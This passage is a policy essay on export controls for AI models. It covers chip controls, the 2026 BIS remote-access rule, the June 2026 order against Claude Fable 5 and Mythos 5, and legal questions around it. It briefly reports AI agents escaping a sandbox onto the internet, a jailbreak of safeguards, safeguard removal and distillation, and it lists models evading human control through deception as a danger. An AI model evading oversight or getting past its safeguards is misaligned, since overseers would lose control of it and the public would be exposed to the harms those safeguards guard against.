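### Where models differ from encryption software

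A published model shares the traits that made PGP hard to control. People can copy it freely, it keeps working without its developer, and someone can put it online from a country with different laws. But making and running a model takes much more resources than PGP did.

| | PGP in the 1990s | Large open-weight model | Large hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone needs to make it | Programming skill and an ordinary computer | Thousands of AI chips, or someone else's model to build on | The same |
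| What someone needs to run it | A personal computer | Perhaps a few dozen AI chips for one copy | An account with the provider |
| How its maker can improve it | A longer key, at almost no cost | Better methods, or more chips and data | The same |
| Whether its maker can withdraw it | No | No | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights |

One programmer wrote PGP, but a hobbyist can understand how a notable AI model works and still lack the computing power to train one. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chips improved much more slowly, so most of the growth came from developers buying more of them.

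Sastry and colleagues also estimated, in early 2024, that running one copy of a model takes a few dozen chips, though the number depends on the model. Smaller open-weight models run on a home computer, and developers keep finding ways to improve their performance. But someone who steals the weights of a leading model may still lack the means to run it, and a government can watch for large purchases of chips.

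A copy of PGP also stayed nearly as good as anything that came later, because a long key was already too hard to break. Models go out of date quickly, which makes it easier to limit access to the best ones. But an old model that can help someone grow a dangerous virus will still be able to do so, and its owner may even improve it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that fine-tuning and other work after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

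The biggest difference from PGP is hosted access, which lets a company switch off a model for all its users. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Such controls can be crude. The order in theory let US citizens keep using the models, but in practice it was a blanket ban, according to CFR, a foreign-policy think tank.

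### Chips as a chokepoint

Export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than those on physical goods, as Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. The obvious response is to control the physical part of AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make chips easier to govern than weights:

- **Detectability.** A leading training run uses thousands of chips in a large building with its own cooling and power supply.
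- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people can't use the same computing power at once.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one works.
- **Concentrated supply.** A few firms dominate chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print the smallest circuits, and nobody can quickly replace them.

Large training runs are visible because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Heim and Koessler calculate how many operations a chip performs by multiplying its speed by the time it runs. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that each achieves 40% of that speed. To perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 1047, within 100 days, a developer would need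 about 29,000 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts for each server of eight chips, the servers would draw about 37 megawatts, excluding cooling.

A large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide, though Sastry and colleagues point out that someone could put one underground or inside another industrial site. Even when inspectors know about a data centre, they can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a model, answering users' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. To find out, they would have to rely on the owner to monitor customers and report on them, which would reduce the customers' privacy.

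The US controls on China that began in October 2022 cover the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. They exempt gaming chips to avoid disrupting ordinary trade, but this exemption may become a weakness as those chips improve. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that well-designed controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and use leading models, and give the United States time to spread its own AI.

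Controls can also encourage the target country to become self-sufficient. Chinese firms reportedly stockpiled chipmaking equipment, and Huawei put an advanced Chinese-made chip in its phones. Sastry and colleagues report that some observers took this as evidence that the controls had sped up the development of China's chip industry, while others replied that China had been working towards independence long before 2022. Choosing between these views is hard because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

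### Training on scattered computers

Howard's volunteers would avoid the chokepoint by using gaming computers that people already own, which governments can't easily take away. Whether the plan would work depends more on the connections between the computers than on how many there are.

If a good gaming card can perform 100 trillion operations per second and achieves 30% of that during training, about 106,000 cards running all year would perform 10^26 operations. A popular online game has more players than that, so a large community of volunteers could in principle supply enough cards.

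But the cards would have to train the same model. In the simplest method, each group of machines processes some text, calculates how the weights should change, and shares those changes with the other groups before they all continue. For a model with a trillion weights, the changes fill about two terabytes, and sending them once over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would take 44 hours. In a training run with 10,000 such exchanges, just the communication would take about 50 years. The weights alone would also fill more than 80 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and those cards would have to exchange data constantly within each step.

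Engineers can reduce this burden by exchanging changes less often and compressing them. Cutting the traffic a thousandfold would shrink those 50 years to under three weeks. It is hard to do this without making the model worse or letting the slowest machine delay the rest, though it may be manageable for small models. For the largest models, Howard's volunteers give reason to doubt that limits on training compute will work forever, but they don't show that the limits fail today.

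A company that rents space in several data centres is a more realistic worry, because those sites have much faster connections than homes. Sastry and colleagues warn that their case for detectability would weaken if training over many data centres or on lower-quality chips became practical. If training were scattered, officials could no longer look for one enormous building, but they could still count the chips when a manufacturer sells them. Scattered training would therefore undermine satellite surveillance well before it undermined export controls.

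### Theft and imitation

Limits on training don't prevent theft, because a thief takes a model that has already been trained. But the weights still have to leave the developer's computers, and the developer can slow this down by restricting outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits per second, sending out a two-terabyte file takes over 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Slowing the traffic doesn't stop an employee who can connect a portable drive to the machines. OpenAI's failure to keep its own agents off the internet in July 2026 also suggests that sealing off a research system is harder than it sounds.

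A rival can imitate a model without access to its weights by sending the hosted version many requests and training a cheaper model on the answers, a method called distillation. The copy is inexact and may lack abilities that the requests didn't exercise, but the rival avoids much of the cost of discovering how to make a model behave well. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect such attempts on Fable 5. A provider can also limit how much each customer uses the service, but a patient imitator can open more accounts.

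### How far behind the open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that models anyone can download were only about four months behind the best hosted ones. The gap would be much larger if controls and secrecy worked well.

A four-month lag matters more in AI than it would in most industries. If the same lag applied to agents' time horizons, which METR found were doubling about every 89 days, the best open-weight model could manage tasks only about 40% as long as the best model overall could. The lag probably also differs from one ability to another, so an average is a poor measure of the lag in a specific dangerous ability, such as attacking networks.

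China's progress shows that a developer can be short of chips without falling far behind. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, Chatham House (2026) accepts the evidence that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. But the controls didn't stop DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from publishing highly competitive open-weight models. Chatham House argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs, which need less computing power.

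Training a model of a given ability also keeps getting cheaper. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed. If they halved that number every year, for example, the two trends together would cut the cost of training a model from $100 million, Howard's figure for a leading model in 2023, to about $5 million three years later. Many ordinary businesses could soon reach a limit that only a few giant companies could reach at first.

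The leading developers benefit from the same savings, however, and spend the money on larger models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. The falling cost of training therefore helps us predict how soon others will have today's abilities, but doesn't mean that they will catch up with the leaders. Governments face two problems, because a given level of danger costs less to reach each year, while the most capable models may stay in few hands for much longer.

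A writer for Just Security, an online law and policy journal, concludes that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open-weight releases and the communities that adapt them have spread innovation around the world. American law has limited reach over a model that a Chinese company publishes. Lawfare reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions could persuade American companies not to host such a model or build products on it, but they wouldn't delete the copies that people already have.

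### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

Chinese companies have had several ways around controls on the best chips. They could get a middleman to divert the chips through another country, have a foreign factory make chips to their own designs, or rent chips in someone else's data centre. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly up the list of AI chip importers in the early 2020s. The article suggests that some of those chips went on to China illegally, but it questions the need to smuggle chips when renting them to Chinese customers appeared to be legal.

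The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule should keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

The main provision works like this:

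1. A company wants to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States.
2. It has to find out whether the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including China.
3. If it knows that the data centre does so, it needs a licence. BIS decides each application individually.
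4. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows, unless the exporter resolves the doubt first.

The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. A data centre that later starts renting them to covered companies above the limit needs permission (National Law Review, 2026, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*). Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence. To curb diversion, BIS added a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain recipients whose headquarters or parent is in the United States. A similar requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations (Holland & Knight, 2026, *Controls In The Cloud*). The rule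 also repealed an earlier control on model weights.

### What 12 million units can compute

The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 989.5 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. National Law Review lists how many units of different hardware would exceed the limit.

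| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Because BIS set the limit in units of performance, a data centre can't avoid it by buying fewer, faster chips, and training time at the limit can be calculated without choosing a chip. Dividing the limit of 12 million TPP by 16 gives 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40% of that peak, the useful rate is 3 × 10^17 per second, and 10^26 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or roughly ten and a half years. With 8-bit numbers, the chips can work twice as fast for the same TPP, so the time falls to a little over five years.

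So a Chinese company that stays below the limit at one data centre can't train a model of that size there before it becomes obsolete. The limit is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier US proposal that would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS announced in 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule and has now formally withdrawn it.

The same chips would be enough for smaller jobs. Using 16-bit numbers, they could perform 10^25 operations in just under 13 months, reaching the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. At a few dozen chips per copy, they could also run about 20 copies of a large model at once. O'Brien and colleagues showed that removing the safeguards from a small open-weight model takes only a couple of chips, and no plausible limit on renting chips would prevent that.

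The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", which share work and resources as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that digital links count as well as physical ones, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster among several buildings. But a customer could try renting just under 12 million TPP from each of ten unrelated operators. If all those chips worked together as efficiently as one cluster, the customer would need about 13 months for 10^26 operations. The internet connections would slow the work down, and BIS might well consider the sites linked. The bigger difficulty is detecting the arrangement, since each operator would see only what the customer rents from it.

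Inspectors also could not rely on size to find data centres. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt before cooling. In its 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look carefully at data centres above ten megawatts. The new rule instead depends on honest records about customers and their owners, so officials lose some of the advantage of controlling something physical.

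National Law Review also notes that the rule, as written, doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company could still rent more than 12 million TPP there without triggering the rule. The rule also exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for recommendation systems, such as those suggesting products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

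A court might reject part of the rule. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service and not an export, because the provider sends the customer no chips, software or technology. It had also asked Congress for the power to restrict remote access, which Congress hasn't granted. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. BIS says that its rules have required a licence since 2023 to export chips on behalf of a Chinese company, and that this includes chips for a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power.

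### How much time a restriction can buy

The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Four years of chip controls have made computing power scarcer in China, but they haven't prevented competitive Chinese models. They have probably done more to limit how many models Chinese companies can train and how many users they can serve. Those limits still matter, because an army that can run a hundred copies of an agent can do more than one that can run ten. They are much less useful to a government that mainly fears what a small group could do with one copy.

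The four-month lag of open-weight models behind the leading models is the best available guide to how long restrictions can delay the spread of the leading models' capabilities. It is a rough guide, because the lag also reflects other differences between the two groups, such as money and skill. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview could complete AISI's simulated attack on a company's network. If open-weight models followed four months later, companies with weak defences would have had until about August to improve them.

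Four months is enough time to fix many software flaws, if the people responsible know about them and have good tools. It is a short time to replace old hospital computers, and probably too short to prepare vaccines against a new disease. The delay recurs with each new generation of models, so defenders who get early access can keep a small lead as long as the best developers don't publish their weights. They lose that lead if a thief copies the weights or if another developer publishes an equally good model first.

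Once a model's weights are public, officials can press large websites to remove them and can make it harder to rent the chips that run the biggest models. These measures will discourage casual users, but they won't delete the copies on private drives.

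## What happened when governments classed models as dual-use

To restrict dangerous models, a government has to define them in words that companies can follow and a court can apply. US and European officials have tried several definitions since 2023 and have mostly ended up using training compute. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department named two models instead of writing a definition.

### What a control list needs

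Export control lists describe items by technical specifications that an exporter can measure. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, explains that a trained model could fall under either of two existing categories, software or technology.

Officials can list software by name, with technical parameters. They can also control unlisted software if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. In these rules, technology means specific information, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals. An exporter needs a licence for technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that put the item on the list.

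Suppose a control list covers missiles above a certain range, and a company trains a small model to steer one of them. The model has no other use, so it is specially designed for the missile. A general-purpose model might write similar guidance software if an engineer asked, but it has many other uses and nobody designed it for missiles. It is hard to call the model "required" either, since the engineer could write the software without it. Brockmann thinks that basic machine-learning algorithms would usually fail the "required" test for the same reason, even when the finished model passes it. He also warns that controls can't cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting trade.

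Narrow military models are easier to classify because arms makers often collect and label their own training data, and their choice of data shows what they want the model to do. Governments can learn very little about a developer's intentions from the training data of a general-purpose model.

Export laws also have catch-all rules for unlisted items. An exporter may need a licence for any item going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to military users in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. These rules suit general-purpose models better than control lists do because they depend on the customer and the intended use. But a company with millions of users seldom knows what each of them is doing. Customs officers also have no physical shipment to inspect, and Brockmann says officials may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation.

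Another approach is to define software by what it does. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried this in 2013 with intrusion software, the programs people use to break into computers. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article by Michael Aaron Cody, says the definitions were vague enough to cover legitimate penetration testing. Security researchers objected, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule. Anthropic's classifiers have the same difficulty with requests to find flaws in a program.

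### A definition based on danger

President Biden made "dual-use foundation model" a legal term in Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. To meet the definition, a model had to have been trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of weights and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

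- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

Despite its name, the definition has little to do with the civil-military sense of "dual-use". None of its examples mentions an army, and a novice with a biological weapon is the kind of danger that research ethicists worry about. Another example, evading human control, isn't a use, since it involves a model escaping its user's control. The order also counted a model as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards. This was sensible, given later evidence, such as OpenAI's security models, that refusal training leaves the underlying ability largely intact.

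A company can't tell whether its model meets such a definition without extensive testing, and in 2023 there were no agreed tests. The order therefore required developers to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, so the drafters evidently accepted that a small, specialised model could be dangerous.

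Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. They didn't need permission to train, publish or export anything. Howard's argument about concentrated power was directed at licensing. It is much weaker against a reporting requirement, because reporting doesn't change who has the model.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. That was too short a time to show whether reporting made anyone safer. The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the definition was revoked, because BIS had already adopted it for a much stricter rule.

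### The control on unpublished weights

A week before Trump took office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most advanced models to the export control list under code 4E091. The law firm Simpson Thacher's summary, *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), calls it the first US export control on AI models.

As a list entry, 4E091 was well made. It covered a definite item, the file of weights, and left out the model's architecture and other code. It also had a measurable parameter, since it applied only to models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, including any fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that BIS didn't think any existing model met the test yet, and lists three exclusions:

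1. The entry didn't cover weights that anyone had published.
2. It didn't cover a closed model built on a published one, as long as the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
3. It didn't cover a closed model that took less computation to train than the most powerful published model.

Because of the last exclusion, the threshold could rise without any decision by BIS. If a company published the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, exporters could send any closed model below that figure abroad without a licence. The reasoning resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's test of marginal risk, since withholding a model from foreigners achieves little if they can download a better one. But training compute is only a rough measure of how good a model is.

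BIS said it exempted published weights because the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. 4E091 therefore covered only unpublished weights. It would have affected companies that wanted to run a closed model in a foreign data centre or sell a copy to a foreign firm, but a developer could have published the same weights without a licence.

BIS also claimed authority over models made abroad using chips covered by US export rules. In an example from Simpson Thacher, a Chinese company would have needed an American licence to give its own model to another Chinese company inside China. BIS would normally have refused licences outside a limited number of allied destinations. It is hard to see how American officials would have learned of such a transfer.

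Nobody found out how well these controls worked. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The chip rule of November 2026 rescinded it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* quotes a statement in the new rule that the earlier one "has never been enforced". Holland & Knight's list of the changes includes the removal of 4E091 and of the claim over foreign-made weights, but no new control on weights to replace them.

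### Two European laws

European law treats the two senses of "dual-use" separately. The EU's dual-use regulation covers exports and mostly concerns the civil-military sense. Its list has no entry written for general-purpose models, so European exporters have to rely on the general tests for software and technology and on the catch-all rules, one of which covers unlisted surveillance tools that a foreign government might use for repression. Brockmann suggested that the EU or Wassenaar members add entries for particular sensitive kinds of AI, such as facial recognition.

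The AI Act covers models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they were made, but excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It uses the term "systemic risk" rather than "dual-use". It presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. The risks listed in the Act's preamble include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, much the same dangers that Biden's order named.

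Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt them from these duties, whereas 4E091 didn't cover models with published weights.

| Measure | What it covers | How officials identify a model | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Dual-use foundation models | Dangerous abilities, with 10^26 operations as a stopgap | Reports to the government |
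| US list entry 4E091 (January 2025 to November 2026, never enforced) | Unpublished weights | 10^26 operations, with exclusions | An export licence |
| EU dual-use regulation | Listed items, and unlisted ones for certain uses | No entry for general-purpose models | An export licence |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 operations, open to challenge | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |

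EU rules might require a developer to test a model thoroughly before offering it in Paris, yet let the developer send it to a buyer on another continent without a licence. That is a gap if the main fear is foreign armies, but judging a model by what it can do, whatever the buyer's nationality, makes sense if the main fear is an epidemic or an attack on hospitals. The EU threshold measures only training compute, but the Commission can override it in individual cases, which makes it better than a fixed limit.

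### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new models. Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter about Claude Fable 5, its public model, and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for vetted organisations. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

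In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to News Times (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone.

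Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a weakness like this, no leading developer could release anything. It didn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute, with transparent rules and technical evidence.

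The reason for the order is still disputed. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's findings about Fable 5 reached officials through its chief executive, Andy Jassy. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) says at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work considers it defensive research, not a jailbreak. Hoefer also mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and that officials feared the group might copy the model's abilities by distillation. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody in government raised the matter with it.

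Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, after what Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense daily talks. It let a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without saying what these were. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for a few days it was easier to get permission for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, which only vetted organisations had ever had.

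The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Lutnick, quoted by Fortune (2026), publicly explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could not tell from that explanation which test its own model would have to pass.

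OpenAI never received such a letter, as far as the public record shows. On the day of the exemptions, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. DW, a German broadcaster, reports that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. This voluntary arrangement kept the model from the general public with much less disruption than the order had caused, though OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse after just watching the government shut down a competitor's best product.

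### What counts as exporting a model

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of the House of Representatives asked whether the Commerce Department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the same section requires, and what authority it had if it hadn't.

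The other ground is a regulation that lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence for an item that might reach a military intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department sends these "is informed" letters fairly regularly. They usually tell a chip company to get a licence before it deals with particular customers in China, and a public rule often follows. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities of Anthropic's models gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But before this directive, nobody had used that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in every country, regardless of any link to an intelligence service.

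Both grounds require an export, but it isn't obvious that Anthropic had exported anything. The weights of the leading American models usually stay on servers in the United States. Reddie points out that users abroad get access to a capability, while export law is about possession of goods, software or information.

Export law has a concept, the deemed export, that seems to help the government. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled blueprint to an Indian colleague at the next desk, US law treats this as an export to India. The June order treated access to a model the same way. But the colleague learns what is on the blueprint and can reproduce it, whereas a user of Fable 5 receives only answers and never sees the weights.

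BIS had also advised otherwise for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown cites, the agency said that using software remotely is not an export as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies relied on this advice, which was still on the agency's website when the order came out. Congress hasn't passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the agency lacked that power.

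| What might count as the export | When it would happen | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Someone sends the file abroad | Users of a hosted model never receive it |
| An answer | The model gives a foreign user controlled technical information | Most answers contain nothing controlled |
| Access to the model | A foreign user is able to send requests | Earlier official advice treated remote use as no export |

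Treating a model's answer as the export would require the least new law. If a model told a foreign user how to build a listed missile part, a court could liken the answer to a blueprint. But this would justify controls only on particular answers, which a provider can try to block with filters, and not on the whole model. To treat the model itself as controlled technology, officials have to say which listed item it is "required" for, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter doesn't identify one. Brockmann's difficulty with general models therefore applied here too, although Lutnick had avoided needing a technical parameter by naming the models.

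Treating access to a model as the export comes closest to what officials feared, but it is hard to limit. Greenberg Traurig warned American companies that they might violate the order through their own software. If a firm's sales program automatically sends text to Fable 5, and a foreign employee uses the program, the firm may have made an export even if nobody there has opened a chatbot. Mayer Brown thinks that officials may have meant only to address the models' hacking abilities, not to claim authority over all AI models. In that case, BIS could use the control list's existing temporary category for new technologies to publish the technical features that concern it, and developers could tell whether their models were covered.

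On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction to stop its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so the department could make the same claim again and another customer could bring the same challenge.

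### Whether the order was justified

Hoefer describes two ways to decide when a model needs export controls. Under the incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether the model lets an adversary do significantly more than they could with other available tools. Under the capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence in June relied on the incremental-risk approach, while the strongest defence of the order relies on the capability-based one.

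That defence starts from the fact that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. A government that waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may not have it until after an attack. There was also evidence of foreign misuse of hosted American models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it confidently linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology firms and government bodies. Cody cites Anthropic's estimate that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

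A supporter could add that hosted access is the best place for such caution because a mistake there can be reversed, as when Anthropic switched Fable 5 back on after 19 days. Some of the worry remained even if the demonstrated flaws were minor, as Anthropic argued. The demonstration suggested that someone could get past some of the safeguards on Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Officials who couldn't tell how far the technique would go had a reason to stop and check.

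But the order did not restrict comparable models. Cody points out that AISI tested GPT-5.5 on the same 32-step simulated attack as Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April, and GPT-5.5 in one of ten. With so few attempts, this is weak evidence of a difference between them, and neither result measures Fable 5 or Mythos 5. If a Chinese hacker could use GPT-5.5 throughout June, withholding Anthropic's models probably hindered him little. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 could also have easily evaded a nationality rule, since it had posed as a legitimate security company to get Claude's help.

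Some of the harm from the shutdown fell on defenders. Cody reports that members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted organisations, had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software before the shutdown. Axios adds that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered. Some people also suspected that the administration was singling Anthropic out, because the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security mentions this speculation, which remains unconfirmed, and says that the Commerce Department could end it by publishing guidance on the threat it had in mind.

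On the public evidence, a pause of a few days while experts examined the technique would have been defensible. A worldwide ban on foreigners, with no stated reason or end date, was a poor way to get that pause, although officials may have known things they didn't publish. Even a much better order would have needed a standard to apply. Hoefer notes that a government centre already tests leading models under agreements with the developers, including with their safeguards removed. No published rule sets out which test results lead to which restrictions. He suspects that officials will drift towards the capability-based approach simply because it is easier to administer. Almost any leading model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, while judging incremental risk requires detailed knowledge of every rival model.

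Congress could give the government a more suitable power than export control. In July Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency authority to shut models down. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the full bill, says his first impression is that it would mostly turn state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and permanently override the states. He worries that enforcement would depend on a single official appointed by the Commerce Secretary. An emergency power would at least apply to dangerous models directly, without treating service to a Canadian customer in Ohio as an export.

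### Whether code and weights are speech

Any US law that requires a licence to publish weights may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The main precedents come from the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Snuffle's source code was expressive enough to be protected speech, even though a computer could run it.

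The panel's decision in Bernstein's case never became binding. According to Lawfare, the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government then settled and let Bernstein post his work. Other courts have still often cited the opinion. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to put encryption programs on his website, and the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules, and said that judges should consider what code does as well as what it expresses.

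The government can regulate even protected speech. If a law restricts speech because of its message, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. If a law is aimed at something else and restricts speech incidentally, courts apply a milder test, which requires an important interest and a burden on speech not much greater than necessary. A rule against exporting encryption was about what the software did, so it had a fair chance under the milder test.

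Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers write and read source code, but nobody writes a model's weights or can understand them by reading them. MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, but a model with a trillion weights would fill a billion pages at 1,000 numbers to a page. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls source code far more expressive than "opaque model weights" and points out that courts have repeatedly upheld similar restrictions even on source code.

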